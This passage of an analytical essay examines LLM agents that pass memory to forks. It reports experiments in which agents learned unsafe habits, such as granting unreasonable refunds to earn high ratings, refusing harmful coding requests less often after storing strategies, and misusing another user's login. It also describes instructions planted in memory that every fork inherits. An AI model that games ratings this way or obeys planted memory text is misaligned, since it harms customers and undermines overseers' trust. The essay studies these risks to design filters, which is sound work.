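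A better model may also benefit less from the notes. In Devarajan and colleagues' experiment, gpt-5.4's solve rate was 62 points higher with an inherited store than without Phronix, while gpt-5.6-sol's was 24 points higher. FORGE also helped weak models most. The pattern reversed on SimSkill's harder tasks, where DeepSeek solved eight more tasks and the weaker Qwen only two more. Notes probably can't help much when a task is far beyond the model that reads them. Even a stronger model will still need to be given facts it can't work out, such as a company's private date format.

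### Gains per generation and in hours

Lo and Zhao's λ is the fraction of the remaining gap that one generation closes. A rough counterpart for agents is the share of failed tasks that turn into successes when they inherit a memory. On SimSkill's easier set, DeepSeek failed six tasks with the critic and retries alone, and the memory reduced this to two (a share of 0.67). For Qwen, the memory removed seven of 24 failures (0.29). Both shares are well above Lo and Zhao's illustrative 0.10, but GLM's is probably near zero.

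Compared with an empty store, Phronix's inherited store cut failures by about three-quarters for gpt-5.4, half for gpt-5.5 and a twelfth for gpt-5.6-sol. The store already covered the tasks tested, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast a lineage would adapt to new tasks.

Projecting any of these shares over many generations would be a mistake, because easy lessons probably come first and a second generation might close much less of the gap. Liu and colleagues tested only SimSkill's final memory and list tests of successive versions as future work. FORGE ran in several stages, but its headline gains are for the whole process.

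On the easier set, the memory from SimSkill's 80 hours of learning let DeepSeek complete one more task in every ten. At that rate, DeepSeek would have to attempt 800 tasks to gain one extra success per hour of learning. Forks can all use the same memory, so 100 of them would reach that total after eight tasks each.

The memory didn't reliably save time on the tasks themselves. On the easier set, DeepSeek and Qwen took longer with the full system than with plain Claude Code, while GLM took about half as long. If a fresh instance took an hour per task and inheritance halved that, a company would recover the 80 hours after 160 tasks.

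Phronix began saving tokens sooner, but on repeated tasks. With gpt-5.4, an agent that started with an empty store used 1.39 million tokens per task, slightly less than the 1.47 million for a single attempt without Phronix. An agent with an inherited store used 0.38 million. If the same tasks came up every month, inheritance would save about 1.1 million tokens per task each month from the second month on.

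## Harmful inheritance and the filters put on it

A fork that inherits its parent's memory also inherits the mistakes in it. Animals largely avoid this problem because the Weismann barrier keeps changes in the body's other cells from reaching the germ cells. A smoker's children don't inherit the mutations in the smoker's lungs, and a roofer's children don't inherit worn knees. The barrier also blocks useful changes, such as a blacksmith's strong arm. Its protection against harmful changes is incomplete, since germ cells pick up mutations of their own.

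Hodgson, summarising his work with Knudsen, argues that Lamarckian inheritance would have to be limited even if it were possible. Replicators hold information that has survived long testing. If too many experiences could rewrite them, organisms would respond to accidental and superficial events and lose crucial information. He and Knudsen also argue that complexity can grow only if copying errors stay rare.

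When an agent is forked, software copies its notes file without errors, and the notes can't alter its frozen weights. But noise can still enter when the agent writes the notes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues studied this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), using three agents that mostly ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The hospital agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly when it used only its 100 original examples, but 13.0% when it also stored a record of every task it did.

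When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents usually imitated the stored output, whether or not it was correct. They then stored their new output, so a mistake could spread from record to record. The 100 good examples were still in memory, but the agents could now also retrieve any of more than 2,000 untested ones.

### What a fork can inherit unwanted

An agent can learn a false lesson from one lucky success. Suppose a database is briefly overloaded and rejects a query. The agent rewrites the table name in capitals and tries again just as the database recovers, then notes that table names must be in capitals. Queries in capitals keep working, so the agent sees no evidence that the note is wrong. This mistake is harmless, but if the agent had concluded that it must wait ten minutes before each query, every fork would inherit that note and waste the time.

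The notes may also contain a customer's phone number or password. Lin and colleagues argue that privacy exposure grows with each generation, because memory passes to offspring undiluted. If each of ten generations serves 50 new customers and nobody deletes anything, the next fork starts with data on 500 people it has never dealt with.

Lin and colleagues argue for this growth but don't measure it. Their claim about dilution also holds better for storage than for use. An agent like SimSkill opens at most ten items per task, so an old note becomes less likely to be opened as each generation adds more. Lin and colleagues also warn that safety notes can get lost among notes about finishing tasks. Opening old notes less often does little to protect privacy, because a password that no agent retrieves is still in the file.

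A fork can also inherit an instruction that an outsider has planted in its parent's memory. If an agent has no lasting memory, resetting it removes the instruction. But in a lineage, the outsider needs to succeed only once, because every full copy of the memory includes the instruction.

Finally, a fork can inherit an unsafe habit that earned its parent good scores. Such a habit is harder to notice because the scores make it look like a useful lesson.

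### Agents that become less safe with experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's self-improvement leads to unintended harm. In one experiment, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. In the logs, they found that the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had started to associate refunds with high ratings.

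They also wrote misleading memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. In one case, a medical agent whose memories showed it successfully reassuring people told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. The models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the memories. Because the memories were handwritten, the results show how much damage bad memories can do, but not how often agents would acquire them.

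In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B build its own memory by distilling strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. They then asked it to write harmful code. Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of requests and carried out 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%, and presumably tried and failed on the remaining 25%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%, which reversed just over a quarter of the drop.

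The longer prompt might have weakened the refusals, whatever the strategies contained. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Seven models built up memories from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. All seven carried out more of these requests than before on each of three tests, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the memories of five models with extra instructions of the same length.

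| Harmful web requests carried out | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length therefore explains little of the effect. It's less clear which feature of the memories causes it. In the earlier experiments on whether agents use the content of their notes, corrupted lessons often worked about as well as real ones. The safety experiment didn't test corrupted memories, so the mere presence of something that looks like a record of past success may have contributed.

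Zhao and colleagues argue that memories of harmless tasks can make an agent less safe because they show it how to act but not when to refuse. For example, an agent with a note on lighting a stove might use it when somebody asks it to start a fire. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless. Adding memories of refusals limited the damage, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

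None of these experiments involved forking an agent. But the weights stayed the same in the memory experiments, so a fork with the same memory should be about as unsafe as its parent, while a fresh instance should be as safe as the parent was at the start.

### Seven filters

An operator can restore part of the Weismann barrier by limiting what a copy receives. The strictest option is to start a fresh instance, which blocks everything in the parent's memory. Shao and colleagues' result without memories supports this, and *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful changes in agents' memories, also reports that attacks succeeded much less often when the agent had no memory. However, a fresh instance also loses every useful lesson in the parent's memory, including those that seemed to help DeepSeek with SimSkill's traffic tasks. It also doesn't protect against a bad lesson that a developer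 has already trained into the weights.

Copying skills but not logs, much as OurArk does, keeps out passwords and personal remarks that appear only in conversations. But it also leaves out the raw records, which agents seem to use more than condensed lessons. Skills can also cause problems. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and other listed details from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records, leaving in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

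Yang, Li and colleagues (*No Attacker Needed*, 2026) found that stored code is also harder to clean than conversation. One user taught an agent a convention, such as "last year" meaning the past 12 months, and another user then asked a related question. The convention spoiled 57% to 71% of the later runs, although the questions were chosen because it was likely to affect them. The researchers then had a model remove such conventions before the agent stored anything. In a chat workspace, this cut the rate from 57% to 6%. On two hospital databases, where the memory included code, the rate fell only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%. The cleaning might remove the sentence defining "last year" but leave a query that still counted back 12 months. Many of these errors would be hard to notice, since on one of the databases 98% of the failures before cleaning were wrong answers rather than missing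 ones.

Recording the source of each entry helps most with private data. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, stored 763 logins from 99 simulated users in one shared memory. For 84.7% of the apps that tasks required, the five notes an agent retrieved included another user's login, but agents rarely used it. When the user's own login was missing and the memory presented a single login from someone else as the user's, misuse became common, and each of seven models used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. A fork that moves from one customer to another could easily be in this position, with the old customer's password but not the new one's.

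In another comparison by So and colleagues, the notes were identical except that one set named each login's owner. Naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one, but each model successfully completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory was correct. Tags at the end of the line were less reliable. A wrong name brought back most of the misuse, so the name should come from the login system rather than the agent's guess.

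Labeling a memory entry with its owner's name still leaves any password it contains in the prompt. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with synthetic users in which separating memory by user, or checking who owned each entry, blocked disclosure between users. An operator who knows who owns each entry can remove one customer's entries before making a fork for another, who would lose little as a result.

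Testing entries before a fork inherits them can block false lessons. Xiong and colleagues compared storing every record with storing only those that passed a check, which was either a model's judgment or a comparison with the known answers.

| Success rate | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new record added | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
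| New records approved by a model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| New records checked against known answers | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The stricter check did best on all three tasks. The model's check helped a lot with hospital records, but on the driving task the agent would have done better with no new entries. Testing uses computing time, and a poor test also rejects good entries.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. For example, the refund habit would pass a test based on customer ratings. *TAME* (2026) warns that keeping whatever succeeds at tasks can fill an agent's memory with high-scoring but untrustworthy shortcuts. The lineage in Lo and Zhao's model similarly settles on its evaluator's wrong target. The test should include requests that the agent ought to refuse, and it should cover the memory as a whole, since the memories in Zhao and colleagues' experiment were individually harmless.

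Expiry dates would remove notes that no longer apply because the environment has changed. They would also limit the build-up of private data. If entries lasted three generations, a fork in the example with 50 customers per generation would start with data on 150 people instead of 500. The main drawback would be losing important notes that are rarely needed, such as how to close the accounts at the end of the year.

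The closest evidence comes from experiments by Xiong and colleagues, who deleted records that agents seldom retrieved. With the stricter check, the deletions cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing its accuracy. The network agent's accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results worked better, raising the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. But when a model judged the results, the same method lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

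Human review could catch passwords, suspicious instructions and lessons that a knowledgeable employee would recognise as false. Xiong and colleagues call their stricter check human evaluation, but they simulated it with the known answers, so it represents a reviewer who never makes mistakes. SimSkill added or revised skills and pages about 550 times in 80 hours, and reviewing each change for five minutes would have taken about 46 hours. The memories that made Zhao and colleagues' agents less safe were harmless individually, so someone reading one entry at a time would probably approve them all.

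Rollback means returning an agent's memory to an earlier saved version. It can limit how long a bad entry lasts, but it doesn't stop a fork from inheriting one. Lin and colleagues point out that text changes are reversible, whereas nobody can precisely undo changes to weights. Returning the customer-service agent to round 50 would have removed the refund lesson, along with everything else it had learned since, but it would not have recovered money already refunded.

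Rolling back a parent also leaves its forks unchanged. If every agent has two forks and the operator discovers a bad note after five generations, 63 agents have it, including the one that wrote it. An operator with a record of each agent's descent and each entry's source could find all 63 copies and delete them without losing the useful lessons.

### When a filter pays

Suppose a share *p* of the entries in a memory is bad. Each good entry saves a fork *g* minutes, and each bad one wastes *h* minutes. A filter removes a share *b* of the bad entries and a smaller share *a* of the good ones. It saves time if

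b·p·h > a·(1 − p)·g, or h/g > (a/b) × (1 − p)/p

Suppose a fork inherits a memory with 90 good entries and 10 bad ones, and each good entry saves ten minutes. A filter removes 80% of the bad entries and 20% of the good ones. The fork loses 18 good entries, which would have saved 180 minutes, and avoids eight bad ones, so the filter saves time overall if each bad entry would waste more than 22.5 minutes. If only two entries in 100 were bad, the threshold would be about two hours.

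The table shows the net minutes a fork saves with the first memory. The second filter removes the same shares of what the first filter leaves.

| Time wasted by each bad entry | No filter | One filter | Two filters | Fresh instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 850 | 710 | 574 | 0 |
| 35 minutes | 550 | 650 | 562 | 0 |
| 4 hours | −1,500 | 240 | 480 | 0 |
| 40 hours | −23,100 | −4,080 | −384 | 0 |

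With these invented numbers, filtering isn't worthwhile when mistakes are trivial, and a fresh instance is best when each mistake sets work back by a week. It would therefore make sense to filter passwords and permission to issue refunds much more strictly than notes on date formats.

Filtering also takes time, but the operator can spread that time over many forks. If a person is the only filter and spends five minutes on each of the 100 entries, the review takes 500 minutes. When a bad entry wastes 35 minutes, the review saves each fork 100 minutes, so it takes five forks to make up the time spent on the review.

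The figures for two filters are probably optimistic, because they are based on the second filter catching 80% of the bad entries the first one missed. Entries that get past one filter are often hard for another to catch. If both filters used customer ratings, the refund lesson would pass both.
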